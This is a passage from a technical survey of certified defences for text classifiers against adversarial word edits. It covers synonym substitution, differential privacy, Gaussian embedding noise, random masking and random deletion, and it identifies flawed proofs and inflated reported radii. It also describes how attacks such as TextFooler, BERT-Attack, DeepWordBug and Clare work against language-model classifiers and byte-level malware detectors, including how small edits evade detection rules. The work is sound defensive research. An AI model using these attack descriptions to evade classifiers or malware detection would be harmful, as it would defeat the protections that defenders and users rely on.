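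In *Text-CRS*, Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing uniformly among synonyms is unrealistic and lowers certified accuracy, and they propose noise that favours close synonyms. Their objection concerns only accuracy, because SAFER's proof covers an attacker's worst choice of synonyms and assumes nothing about how often the attacker picks each one.

### A certificate from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses differential privacy to guarantee robustness against synonym swaps. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without revealing any single record. A randomized calculation meets it at level ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The paper's method, WordDP, treats the text as the database and its words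 as the records.

If the condition holds for all texts within L synonym swaps, the expected score of the correct label can fall by at most a factor of e^ε, and any other score can rise by at most the same factor. The label is therefore safe if

score of the leading label > e^(2ε) × score of the runner-up.

With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the higher-scoring label needs a score above 0.73 for certification at ε = 0.5, above 0.88 at ε = 1 and above 0.95 at ε = 1.5. On IMDB, the share of texts certified approached zero at around ε = 1.5.

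The noise comes from the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy that uses a utility score to set the probability of each outcome. WordDP draws copies from the texts within L swaps of the input, with higher probability for those that the base classifier scores much like the input. No copy is more than e^(ε/2) times as likely to be drawn as another. Calculating the exact probabilities would require running the classifier on every possible copy, so Wang and colleagues instead draw n copies uniformly and weight their scores afterwards, which takes only n + 1 runs.

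The argument has a gap when L is smaller than the number of words. The privacy guarantee requires the original and attacked texts to draw copies from the same pool, but each text's pool contains only the texts within L swaps of it. For example, if L = 1, "fine" can replace "good", and "movie" can replace "film", then the original text "good film" draws from "good film", "fine film" and "good movie". The attacked text "fine film" draws from "fine film", "good film" and "fine movie". The original can never produce "fine movie", so no factor e^ε limits the change in that copy's probability.

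This can produce a false certificate. Suppose the base classifier labels texts with "good" positive and texts with "fine" negative. At ε = 0.1, the positive label gets about 68% of the weighted score on the original text, more than twice the negative label's score. WordDP's condition requires a factor of only 1.22, so it certifies the text. But swapping "good" for "fine" gives the negative label about 68% instead, which changes the prediction.

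The two pools are the same if the attacker may change every word and all words in a synonym set have the same synonyms, which Wang and colleagues assume. But in that case SAFER's overlaps are all 1, and uniform sampling certifies any text whose top class has a lead, while WordDP still requires a lead by a factor of e^(2ε). Wang and colleagues' IMDB experiments limited the attacker to changing, for example, 20 or 40 words, well below the length of an average review, so the certified accuracies they report for those limits lack a valid proof.

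Wang and colleagues criticise SAFER for the time it spends computing intersections between synonym sets. In their tests, WordDP took 6.25 seconds to certify an IMDB review and 3.21 seconds for an AG News item, compared with 230.35 and 96.68 seconds for SAFER. However, a word's overlap doesn't depend on the text it appears in, so a defender can compute it once for the whole vocabulary and store one number per word. Certifying a text then takes one lookup and at most one multiplication per word, plus the classifier runs that both methods need. SAFER's longer times therefore reflect the implementation they tested and aren't inherent to the method.

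They also tested certified texts under attack. The attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonym groups, and replaces names with similar names. WordDP correctly labelled up to 97.2% of the attacked versions of its certified texts on IMDB, but only up to 71.9% on AG News. Its accuracy on unattacked texts was close to 100%, so valid certificates that covered these attacks would have kept the AG News figure close to 100% too. Either PWWS used words outside the defender's synonym sets or some certificates were false, and the experiment can't show which.

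### Gaussian noise on word vectors

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, add Gaussian noise to word embeddings instead of substituting words. Their method, Text-RS, assumes that synonyms have nearby embeddings, so noise about as large as the distance between them should obscure the difference. The standard deviation of each word's noise is at most the distance from the word to the farthest of its five nearest synonyms. Training can reduce this standard deviation and also pulls the embeddings of synonyms closer together.

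For two labels, the certificate follows from the Gaussian bound of Cohen and colleagues. Let p be the class share of the leading label, d the number of words the attacker may replace, and δ the largest distance between a word and one of its synonyms. The label is safe if the noise on each word has a standard deviation σ of at least

σ = √d · δ / Φ⁻¹(p).

The theorem defines d as a proportion of the words in the text, but its proof requires a count of those words, so the count is the right value to use in the formula.

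This formula limits how many words Text-RS can certify. When σ equals δ, the largest value the design allows, d can't exceed the square of Φ⁻¹(p), which is enough for two words at a class share of 0.95, five at 0.99 and nine at 0.999. Covering every word of a 231-word review at a share of 0.99 would take noise about 6.5 times as large as the largest synonym distance. SAFER can cover the same review at no loss if the groups are small, because its noise makes synonyms indistinguishable rather than just harder to tell apart.

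Giving each word its own noise level also conflicts with the proof, which assumes that the original and the attacked text receive the same noise. A replacement word has its own standard deviation, and even small differences in noise are easy to detect in the 300-dimensional embeddings used in the experiments. If the standard deviation of the noise is 10% larger, the squared length of the noise vector is 21% larger on average, an increase of about 2.6 times the standard deviation of that squared length. The certificate is therefore valid only if all synonyms of a word share one noise level, much as SAFER needs sets of equal size.

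Zhang, Yao and colleagues report accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, so their experiments don't show how many texts the theorem covers. On IMDB, with a convolutional network and five attacks that swap synonyms, Text-RS kept accuracy between 80.6% and 85.1%, while the undefended network fell to between 4.4% and 14.5%. With BERT as the classifier and three attacks that use a language model to generate replacements, Text-RS kept accuracy between 37.8% and 40.5%, while undefended BERT fell to between 7.3% and 13.1%. The undefended models were about equally weak in both tests, which suggests that much of the protection depends on the attacker using the expected synonyms.

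### Synonyms as fillers for hidden words

*CluCERT* combines synonym substitution with masking and tests the method on a large language model, ChatGPT-3.5. It masks randomly chosen words and fills each gap with a word of similar meaning from WordNet, embedding neighbours and specialist word lists. It then groups the resulting copies of the text by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. The certified radius supposedly covers replacement by any word, so the defender would not need to know the attacker's synonyms.

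The average radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for masking without fillers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it was 1.16 words compared with 0.80.

These radii lack a sound proof. The argument assumes that hidden words don't affect the copy, but the filler depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "good film" to "awful film" and the noise hides the first word, the original may become "fine film" and the attacked text "dreadful film", so the attacker's word still affects the copy. Choosing each filler based only on the visible words would avoid this problem.

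Discarding copies is also a problem because the bound applies to the shares among all copies. If an edit is visible in 10% of all copies and only the largest group, containing 60%, is counted, the edit could affect one sixth of the counted votes. It could also change which group is the largest. Having a language model first select the most important words creates a similar problem. The radius applies to the shortened text, and changing one word in the original may affect whether several others are selected.

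### When the attacker uses a different synonym table

The main objection to synonym-based certificates is that the defender must know which synonyms the attacker will use. Zeng and colleagues call this unrealistic, since nobody can impose a synonym table on an attacker. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, chooses from up to 50 replacements for each word. BERT-Attack generates its candidates for each text with a language model, so no table could list them in advance. DeepWordBug introduces spelling errors rather than synonyms. The assumption is still common. For example, *S-GBT*, from June 2026, assumes that the attacker replaces each word only with its nearest neighbours within a fixed embedding distance.

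Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested how SAFER performs when its synonym table differs from the attacker's. Using BERT as the base classifier on AG News, they ran SAFER once with the attacker's table and once with a table built from different word vectors. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
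| SAFER with the attacker's table | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% |
| SAFER with a different table | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% |

Using the wrong table lowered accuracy by about 14 or 15 percentage points, although SAFER still did better than no defence. The tables overlapped substantially. About 70% of the words in the defender's table also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's table contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. However, a certificate requires coverage in the other direction, because it is void if the defender's table lacks even one of the attacker's replacements.

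The table also shows SAFER losing half of its accuracy when it uses the same synonyms as the attacker. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the certificate applies to votes, and Li and colleagues instead averaged the base classifier's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so a few copies with extreme values can move the average much further than they could move a vote.

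With votes, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to a weakness of the attack. TextFooler tries single replacements and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label, but when nearly all copies vote alike, a single replacement has no visible effect and the search stalls. Zeng and colleagues report the same 78.6% but say that SAFER used the same table as TextFooler, whereas the two have separate tables in Li and colleagues' general set-up. The figure is therefore poor evidence for or against the objection.

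Zeng and colleagues also tested SAFER against attacks that use replacements outside its synonym table. With voting, its accuracy was 63.4% under BERT-Attack and 78.4% under DeepWordBug, which introduces spelling errors. With averaged logits, its accuracy was 29.0% and 31.9%. SAFER thus has some practical value against replacements outside its table, but these numbers depend heavily on how well the attack searches, and no certificate guarantees them.

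On long texts, random synonym substitution may help more than masking, even with the wrong synonym table. In Li and colleagues' IMDB test, SAFER, run with a different table and averaged logits, kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler and 40.0% under TextBugger, while Zeng and colleagues' masking method kept 22.0% and 18.0%. On AG News, masking did better under both attacks.

One reply to the objection is to accept the limit and state it with the certificate. The guarantee then covers swaps within a published synonym table, and other defences have to handle other edits. For example, Zhang and colleagues note in *Text-CRS* that a spell checker can easily correct many typos. But the certificate applies to the corrected text, so it protects the original input only if the checker restores the right word.

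A defender can also enlarge the table to include every synonym source an attacker is likely to use. This works well as long as the groups stay small, but each added link may join two of them. Two separate groups of 60 words both fit within K = 100, so they don't reduce the overlaps. A single link between them creates a group of 120, in which overlaps can fall to 0.8. Four words with that overlap in a review may bring the product down to 0.41, too low for any certificate. Raising K to 120 would restore the overlaps, but the noise would mix the meanings of both groups. Even an enlarged table can't include every word that a language model might propose.

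Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "OOV" token, standing for any out-of-vocabulary word, to every synonym set. They call the idea naive, and it would fail with their own construction. The token would be a synonym of every word, so the whole vocabulary would become one connected group. The token's perturbation set could contain only K of those words and would share almost nothing with most other words' sets, which would reduce those words' overlaps to nearly zero.

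The defender could instead keep the old groups, add the token to each perturbation set, and leave it unchanged wherever it appears in the input. With K = 100, the noise would turn a word into the token in only one copy out of 101. In the worst case, an attacker who replaced one known word with an unknown one could then reduce a class share of 0.99 to zero. The loss is tolerable only if the noise chooses the token most of the time, which would hide most of the text.

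## Certifying against arbitrary word replacement with random masking

Replacing words with a mask symbol removes the need for synonym sets, because the symbol is the same whichever word it replaces. Levine and Feizi developed this kind of noise for images, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text as RanMASK.

### Randomized ablation of images

Levine and Feizi keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and remove, or ablate, the rest. So that the base classifier can distinguish a removed pixel from a black one, they encode each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a removed pixel as (0, 0), which no real pixel can have. The encoding mattered little, since replacing removed pixels with the average grey instead reduced the median certified radius on MNIST only from 8 pixels to 7.

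The median certified radius is the largest number of edits for which at least half of the test inputs are both correctly classified and certified. Misclassified inputs count as failures at every radius.

On MNIST, the median first rises and then falls as more of the 784 pixels stay visible.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
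| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Keeping more pixels visible makes the base classifier more accurate, but a changed pixel also appears in more copies. Beyond 45 visible pixels, the classifier already labels most copies correctly, so its accuracy can improve only a little.

These radii were much larger than those of Lee and colleagues, whose noise replaces pixels with random values. The medians were 8 pixels against 4 on MNIST and 16 against 1 on ImageNet, where the 1 is a single colour channel of one pixel. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to masking, which shows the classifier which pixels are genuine. They compared the two kinds of noise on an input the size of an ImageNet picture, at settings where the same class share certifies one changed value. If all pixel values are equally likely, a masked copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the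 original and a randomized copy about 51,000.

The classifier withstood larger changes than its certificates guaranteed. The Pointwise attack, which only queries the classifier, had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence and 9 for an undefended network. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes the guarantees as often loose, especially when more pixels are changed.

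### The loss for replaced words

Texts vary in length, so Zeng and colleagues fix the masking rate instead of the number of visible words. At a rate of 90%, a 43-word news item keeps 4 words, since 10% of 43 is 4.3. The masking procedure selects these 4 words uniformly at random and replaces the other 39 with the mask symbol.

There are 123,410 ways to choose 4 words out of 43, and 111,930 of them leave out any given word. If the attacker replaces that word, 90.7% of the copies stay the same and 9.3% may change their vote. In general, if h is the number of words in the text, k the number that stay visible and d the number the attacker replaces, the loss is

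loss = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The text has a certificate against d replaced words if the class share minus the loss is more than one half. For 43 words with 4 visible, the values are as follows.

| Words replaced | Loss | Class share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.834 |
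| 5 | 0.402 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.965 |

For seven words the loss is 0.523, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

The formula contains three counts and no information about the vocabulary. Replacing "spend" with "expend", "worthwhile" with "w0rthwhile", or any word with a random string of letters counts as one replaced word, because random masking is equally likely to hide any of these replacements. The certificate therefore covers BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug if they change few enough words, whereas no synonym table could cover these attacks. Zeng and colleagues also require an attacked text to keep the original's meaning, but their proof doesn't use this condition, so a certificate against one replaced word holds even if the attacker changes "love" to "hate".

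Like every guarantee stated in Hamming distance, this one fails if the attacker changes the number of words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that RanMASK cannot certify against deleted words. They suggest that it can cover inserted words if one adds a blank token to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word. But the proof would then apply to the text with the blanks in it, and the defender can't know in advance where to put them.

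### The factor that shrinks the loss

Zeng and colleagues do not subtract the full loss. They multiply it by a factor β, which has nothing to do with the masking probability that earlier formulas wrote with the same letter, and certify a text if

class share − β × loss > 0.5.

For a given set of attacked positions, β is the proportion of copies that vote for the label, among copies of the original text that leave at least one of those positions unmasked. With this definition the inequality is correct, because an attacker can only take away votes that the label already had. If 70% of the affected copies voted for the label, it can lose at most those votes.

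But β depends on which positions the attacker picks, so a certificate has to use the largest β that any choice of positions can give. Zeng and colleagues instead draw sets of positions at random and average β over them. They tested this on AG News and SST-2, with 200 random sets of positions per text and 10,000 random masks for each set. The averages were so close to the class shares that they set β equal to the class share in all their experiments. Both the 2021 preprint and the journal version use this estimate.

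The agreement they measured follows from the set-up and would appear with any classifier. Every copy shows exactly k words, so a random set of d positions has the same probability of overlapping with the words shown in each copy. Averaged over all sets, the affected copies are a fair sample of all copies, and the average β is exactly the class share. The experiment gives no information about the worst set of positions.

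With β equal to the class share p, the condition becomes p × (1 − loss) > 0.5. For the 43-word text, this lowers the required shares for one to six replaced words to 0.551, 0.609, 0.675, 0.750, 0.836 and 0.934. At a class share of 0.88, subtracting the full loss certifies four replaced words (0.88 − 0.334 = 0.546) but not five (0.88 − 0.402 = 0.478). The estimate β = p certifies five (0.88 × 0.598 = 0.526).

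Simple counting shows how the estimate can lead to a false certificate. A ten-word review with three words visible in each copy has 120 possible copies, and 36 of them show the word "superb". Suppose the base classifier labels 90 copies positive, including all 36 with "superb".

- The class share is 90/120 = 0.75, and the loss for one replaced word is 36/120 = 0.30.
- The estimate subtracts 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225. This leaves 0.525, so it certifies the review against any one replaced word.
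- The attacker replaces "superb" with "dreadful", and the classifier labels all 36 copies that show the new word negative.
- Only 54 of the 120 copies still vote positive, a share of 0.45, and the smoothed classifier's label changes.

For the position of "superb", β is 1, so subtracting the full loss gives the correct bound, 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Sampling would not reveal the mistake, because with 5,000 random copies the lower confidence limit on the class share would be about 0.74, and the estimate would still give a bound of about 0.515.

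Such a classifier is plausible. Zeng and colleagues discuss sentences in which "love" is the only positive word among neutral ones. The classifier labels copies correctly more often when they show that word than when they mask it, and an attacker would replace that word first.

Zeng and colleagues introduce β because attacks often fail once the noise hides some of the replaced words. This effect may well be real, but it concerns votes on the attacked text, and β counts votes on the original. The proof has a separate term for copies that show a replaced word and still get a correct vote. It sets this term to zero because the worst possible classifier would give no such votes. The fragility of attacks explains why the smoothed classifier often does better than its certificate, but it does not justify a larger certificate. The average of β equals the class share, so β must be close to 1 on texts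 that the base classifier labels almost perfectly, although Zeng and colleagues state that it is far below 1 by definition.

The defender can still make valid use of the positions. For each set of d positions, the defender counts the copies that mask every word in the set and vote for the label. An attacker who replaces those words cannot change these votes, so the text is safe if the count exceeds half of all copies for every possible set. However, the sampling error must be small for all sets at once, and a 43-word text has 962,598 sets of five words. With 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires a margin of about 0.041. At a class share of 0.88, even the most favourable case, in which β is 0.88 for every set, leaves only 0.526 − 0.041 = 0.485, which is below one half. With 50,000 copies, the margin shrinks to 0.013 and the text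 can be certified against a fifth replaced word. For most users, setting β to 1 is simpler and loses little.

Later papers differ in how they handle the factor β. Chen and colleagues subtract the full loss in their certificate for masked tokens, as Levine and Feizi did for pixels. *MaskPure* (2024), which masks words and has a language model fill the gaps before classification, uses RanMASK's estimate. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to the ranking of search results and multiplies the loss by the average relevance score of the masked text. The average raises the same problem, because an attacker will look for words that score well above it. It is therefore worth checking which value of β existing masking code uses before certifying texts with it.

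### The published radii

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 test texts from each of two datasets at 95% confidence, with RoBERTa as the base classifier.

| Dataset | Masking rate | Accuracy | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
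| SST-2 | 50% | 89.3% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

Later papers often quote the median certified radii of five words for AG News and two for SST-2. At 90% masking, training failed on SST-2 and the classifier did no better than guessing. At that rate, a 19-word sentence keeps two words, and these rarely include the one or two that express an opinion. A news item usually contains many words that point to its topic, so four random words are often enough to classify it.

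The reported radii are probably too high, partly because of β. The published procedure also increases the number of replaced words from zero until the condition fails, then returns that number. The correct radius is one less, the last number at which the condition held.

The reported medians suggest that the experiments contained the same mistake. With 30% of the words masked, each word is visible in about 70% of the copies, so the loss for one replaced word is 0.70. Even with the estimated β, at most 0.30 remains. No text can have a certificate at this masking rate, but the reported median for SST-2 is one word. On AG News at 60% masking, replacing two words in a 43-word text causes a loss of about 0.64, which also rules out a certificate, but the reported median is two.

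Subtracting one gives median radii of four words on AG News and one on SST-2, still with the estimated β. Using the full loss instead would lower some radii further. If a 43-word text has a radius of four under the estimate, its class share is between about 0.75 and 0.84, and over most of that range the full loss certifies only three words. For a 19-word sentence at 70% masking, a radius of one requires a class share above 0.82 with the full loss, compared with 0.73 with the estimate.

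In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues trained and certified RanMASK again on AG News and on four datasets of longer texts. Each table cell gives the accuracy, then the median certified radius in words.

| Dataset | 80% masked | 90% masked | 95% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.9%, 2 | 92.4%, 4 | 88.9%, 4 |
| IMDB | 90.2%, 1 | 86.9%, 2 | 50.0%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.9%, 3 | 97.7%, 6 | 96.1%, 11 |
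| LUN | 98.7%, 3 | 97.9%, 6 | 95.6%, 10 |
| SatNews | 93.1%, 2 | 92.1%, 4 | 90.1%, 7 |

On AG News, their median is one word below the original figure at all three masking rates, although their classifiers are slightly more accurate. The counting slip would produce this pattern, but a different β or different training could also have contributed. For AG News at 90% masking, four words is the better figure to quote.

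The number of words that indicate the label seems to matter more than the length of the text. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin e-mails both average about 230 words. At 95% masking, the median radius for the e-mails is 11 words, while accuracy on the reviews drops to 50%, no better than guessing. A few random words are often enough to identify an advertisement as spam, but most words in a film review describe the film without judging it.

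Chen and colleagues describe a limit on the certified radius that applies to any method. Let K be the smallest number of words whose removal would erase the meaning that determines the label. An attacker who replaces those K words produces a text that deserves a different label, so a classifier that always follows the meaning cannot have a radius above K − 1. For a sentence with a single word of praise, K is 1 and the largest sensible radius is zero, since a classifier with a larger radius would keep its label even after the meaning had changed.

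### Accuracy under attack

Zeng and colleagues also ran three attack programs against RanMASK. The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 100 random copies per prediction.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Training on attacked texts | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
| RanMASK at 90%, averaged logits | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
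| RanMASK at 90%, votes | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

RanMASK performs best under all three attacks when it takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions. When it averages the classifier's logits instead, it does worse under BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug than a model trained on attacked texts.

Longer news items were harder to attack. Under TextFooler, RanMASK's accuracy rose from 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for items of more than 50 words. Accuracy showed no such trend on SST-2, which Zeng and colleagues attributed to longer sentences having hardly more opinion words than shorter ones.

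For SST-2 they used a masking rate of 30%, which preserves accuracy but cannot certify even one replaced word. Voting raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.4% to 12.9%. They then changed the noise to more often hide words that a language model finds unlikely in their context, reasoning that these are more likely to come from an attacker. Accuracy rose to 23.4% under TextFooler and from 27.5% to 41.7% under DeepWordBug. This variant has no certificate at any masking rate, because the formula for the loss assumes that every set of words is equally likely to stay visible. When the noise depends on the text, replacing one word can also change how often the others stay visible.

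On IMDB, a masking rate of 30% raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 0.5% to 18.0% with voting and to 23.5% with averaged logits. Accuracy on unattacked reviews rose by one or two percentage points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that masking stops the classifier from relying on words that have little to do with the label.

### How voting misleads attack programs

Zeng and colleagues warn that majority voting can make a defence look more robust than it is, because attacks that rely on scores, such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug, stall when nearly all copies of a text get the same label. The same thing happened in Li and colleagues' test of SAFER.

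The effect is greatest when the noise is weak, because the copies are then almost identical and the classifier tends to give them the same label. Zeng and colleagues showed this on AG News with BERT as the base classifier.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| 5% masked, averaged logits | 13.2% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| 5% masked, votes | 68.6% | 63.0% | 77.1% |
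| 90% masked, averaged logits | 47.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| 90% masked, votes | 51.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |

At 5% masking, a replaced word is visible in about 95% of the copies, so masking gives almost no protection and no certificate. Yet when the copies' predictions are combined by voting, 5% masking is the best defence in the table, up to 25 percentage points ahead of 90% masking. Averaging the logits instead reverses the order. A defender who used voting and tuned the masking rate for accuracy under attack would therefore choose a rate that gives no certificate.

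Zeng and colleagues also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is zero when all copies agree and grows as the votes spread. The entropy averaged 0.025 at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%. For SAFER it was 0.006, so SAFER's high accuracy under attack with votes is probably due even more to stalled searches.

Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging logits when testing a defence and voting when using it, since voting hinders real attackers who rely on scores. This makes comparisons between defences fairer, but the classifier being tested is not the certified one, because the certificate applies only to voting. It would be more informative to test the voting classifier with attacks that need only its final label, or that change several words before checking the result. Zeng and colleagues mention both kinds of attack but do not report tests with them.

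Time limits can also inflate measured robustness. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a success for the defence. On SatNews, every attempt by Clare, an attack that can insert and merge words as well as replace them, timed out against RanMASK, so RanMASK's accuracy under attack was the same as its accuracy without one, 91.2%. On AG News, Clare averaged 4,253 queries per text against RanMASK and 8,891 against a faster smoothed classifier that deletes words. RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy and the faster classifier 67.9%, but the faster one faced about twice as many queries.

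## Certifying against inserted and deleted words with random deletion

Masking hides words without removing their positions, so a masked copy is as long as the original text. If an attacker adds one word to a 20-word text, every masked copy of the attacked text has 21 positions instead of 20. The two texts then have no masked copies in common, so the argument from shared copies can't be used to certify anything. Cutting the attacked text back to 20 words would hardly help, because a word inserted at the front shifts every later word by one position.

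Attack programs such as Clare insert words. *CERT-ED* shows a spam e-mail into which Clare inserted two words while attacking an undefended classifier. Huang and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled the edited e-mail as spam, with a certified radius of three edits of any kind.

Randomly deleting words instead of masking them gives a guarantee against inserted and deleted words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) introduced this noise in *RS-Del* to protect malware detectors, which classify program files as sequences of bytes. The noise removes each element of the sequence independently with the same probability, the deletion rate p_del, and closes the gaps.

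### Matching the shortened copies

The noise only deletes words, but the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. The proof only requires that a text and its edited version often produce the same copy after random deletion, which is possible for all three kinds of edit.

In the earlier pair, "I really like the movie" and "I like the movie lots", the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order) is "I like the movie". At a deletion rate of 0.9, the noise removes "really" from 90% of the copies of the first text and "lots" from 90% of the copies of the second. The copies without these words are random selections from "I like the movie", with the same probabilities for both texts. A class share can therefore differ by at most 0.10 between the two texts. With masking at the same rate, this bound is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, because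 the texts differ in four positions.

The general argument matches deletion patterns, which are choices of which positions to delete. Suppose the input text has n words, the edited text has m words, and their longest common subsequence has l words. Let p be the class share on the input text.

1. A pattern on the text in hand deletes all n − l unshared words with probability p_del^(n − l). Even if all other patterns voted for the label, these must still contribute at least p − 1 + p_del^(n − l) to its share.
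2. Each of these patterns has a partner on the edited text that leaves exactly the same copy, so the base classifier gives both the same label.
3. If the copy has i words, the first pattern deletes n − i words and its partner m − i. Their probabilities therefore differ by the factor p_del^(m − n).
4. The share on the edited text is at least p_del^(m − n) × (p − 1 + p_del^(n − l)).

Huang and colleagues match deletion patterns because the Neyman-Pearson calculation would need the probability of each copy, which is hard to compute when words repeat and several patterns can leave the same copy. They describe their bound as loose for this reason. If no word occurs twice in either text and the shared words keep their order, the Neyman-Pearson calculation gives the same bound. Moved words can also make the bound loose. The longest common subsequence of "great film" and "film great" has one word,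 so at a deletion rate of 0.9 the bound allows the class probability to fall by 0.10. But the two texts share every copy except the one that keeps both words, which has a probability of only 0.01.

### The radius formula

Replacing r words leaves the length unchanged and r words unshared with the original text, so the leading label's share is still at least p − 1 + p_del^r. Masking each word independently gives the same loss, so for a given class share, the wider threat model does not reduce the certified radius.

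Replacement is also the most damaging kind of edit, because it both removes an original word and adds a new one. An attacker who can combine insertions, deletions and replacements has no advantage over one who only replaces words, as long as the certificate holds.

In *RS-Del*, the leading label has to keep more than half of the votes. Huang and colleagues extended the method to several labels in *CERT-ED* by also bounding the runner-up. After r replacements the leading share may have fallen by 1 − p_del^r, and the runner-up may have risen by the same amount. The leader stays ahead if

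top share − runner-up share > 2 × (1 − p_del^r),

and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊ log_{p_del} ( (2 + runner-up share − top share) / 2 ) ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. In practice, a lower confidence limit replaces the top share and an upper one replaces the runner-up's.

Comparing the top two labels is equivalent to the majority test when there are only two labels, but can certify more edits when there are more than two. For example, if the leading topic of a news item has a share of 0.65, the runner-up has 0.10, and the deletion rate is 0.9, the majority test certifies one edit and the comparison certifies three.

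The table gives the radius for shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and the largest radius the noise allows even if all copies vote alike.

| Deletion rate | Radius at 0.95 and 0.05 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 68 |

The last column depends on the deletion rate alone. Once the base classifier is nearly unanimous, only a higher rate can increase the radius.

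The malware results show how close a classifier can come to this maximum. Huang and colleagues smoothed MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes, and tested it on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The undefended network was 98.9% accurate.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
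| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

Program files are so long that 0.5% of a file's bytes are usually enough to classify it. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median certified radius is only about 0.06% of the file size, but radii this small can still matter. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could probably evade most of those rules with edits that small.

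Attackers rarely want a harmless program to look malicious, so the detector can favour the "malicious" label. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for that label, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes but reduced the radii for harmless files. The deletion rate was still 99.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. By their formula, a radius of 582 bytes requires that share to be at most about 5%.

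The proof works for any unit of deletion, such as a byte, a machine instruction, a character or a word, as long as the attacker's edits are counted in the same unit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the formula to datasets, with whole examples in place of words.

### Attackers limited to one kind of edit

If the attacker can only insert or only delete words, the general bound gives larger radii. The radii in the table are for two labels, a 0.95 share for the leading label and a deletion rate of 0.9, and are measured in edits to the text being classified.

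| Edit | Lowest leading share after r edits | Radius | Share at the radius | Share after one more edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words | 0.95 − 1 + 0.9^r | 5 | 0.540 | 0.481 |
| Insert words | 0.95 × 0.9^r | 6 | 0.505 | 0.454 |
| Delete words | 1 − 0.05 / 0.9^r | 21 | 0.543 | 0.492 |

Deleted words do so little damage because every copy of the shorter text could also have come from the text being certified, so each deletion multiplies the other label's share of 0.05 by at most 1/0.9. Inserted words create new copies, and in the worst case the classifier gives all of them the other label.

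In general, the radius for insertions into the input text is log_{p_del}(1/(1 + top share − runner-up share)), rounded down. The radius for deletions from it is log_{p_del}(1 + runner-up share − top share), also rounded down. If an attacker can insert and delete words but can't replace a word in a single edit, the insertion radius applies. If replacement is allowed, the radius is the same as for insertion, deletion and replacement together.

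The meaning of these figures depends on whether the classified text is the original or the attacked version. In a test on clean texts, it is the original, and the bounds cover 6 inserted or 21 deleted words. In use, a defender receives a text that someone may already have edited and wants to know whether the original would have had the same label. Recovering the original means deleting the words an attacker inserted or restoring the words they deleted, so the bounds then cover an attacker who inserted up to 21 words or deleted up to 6.

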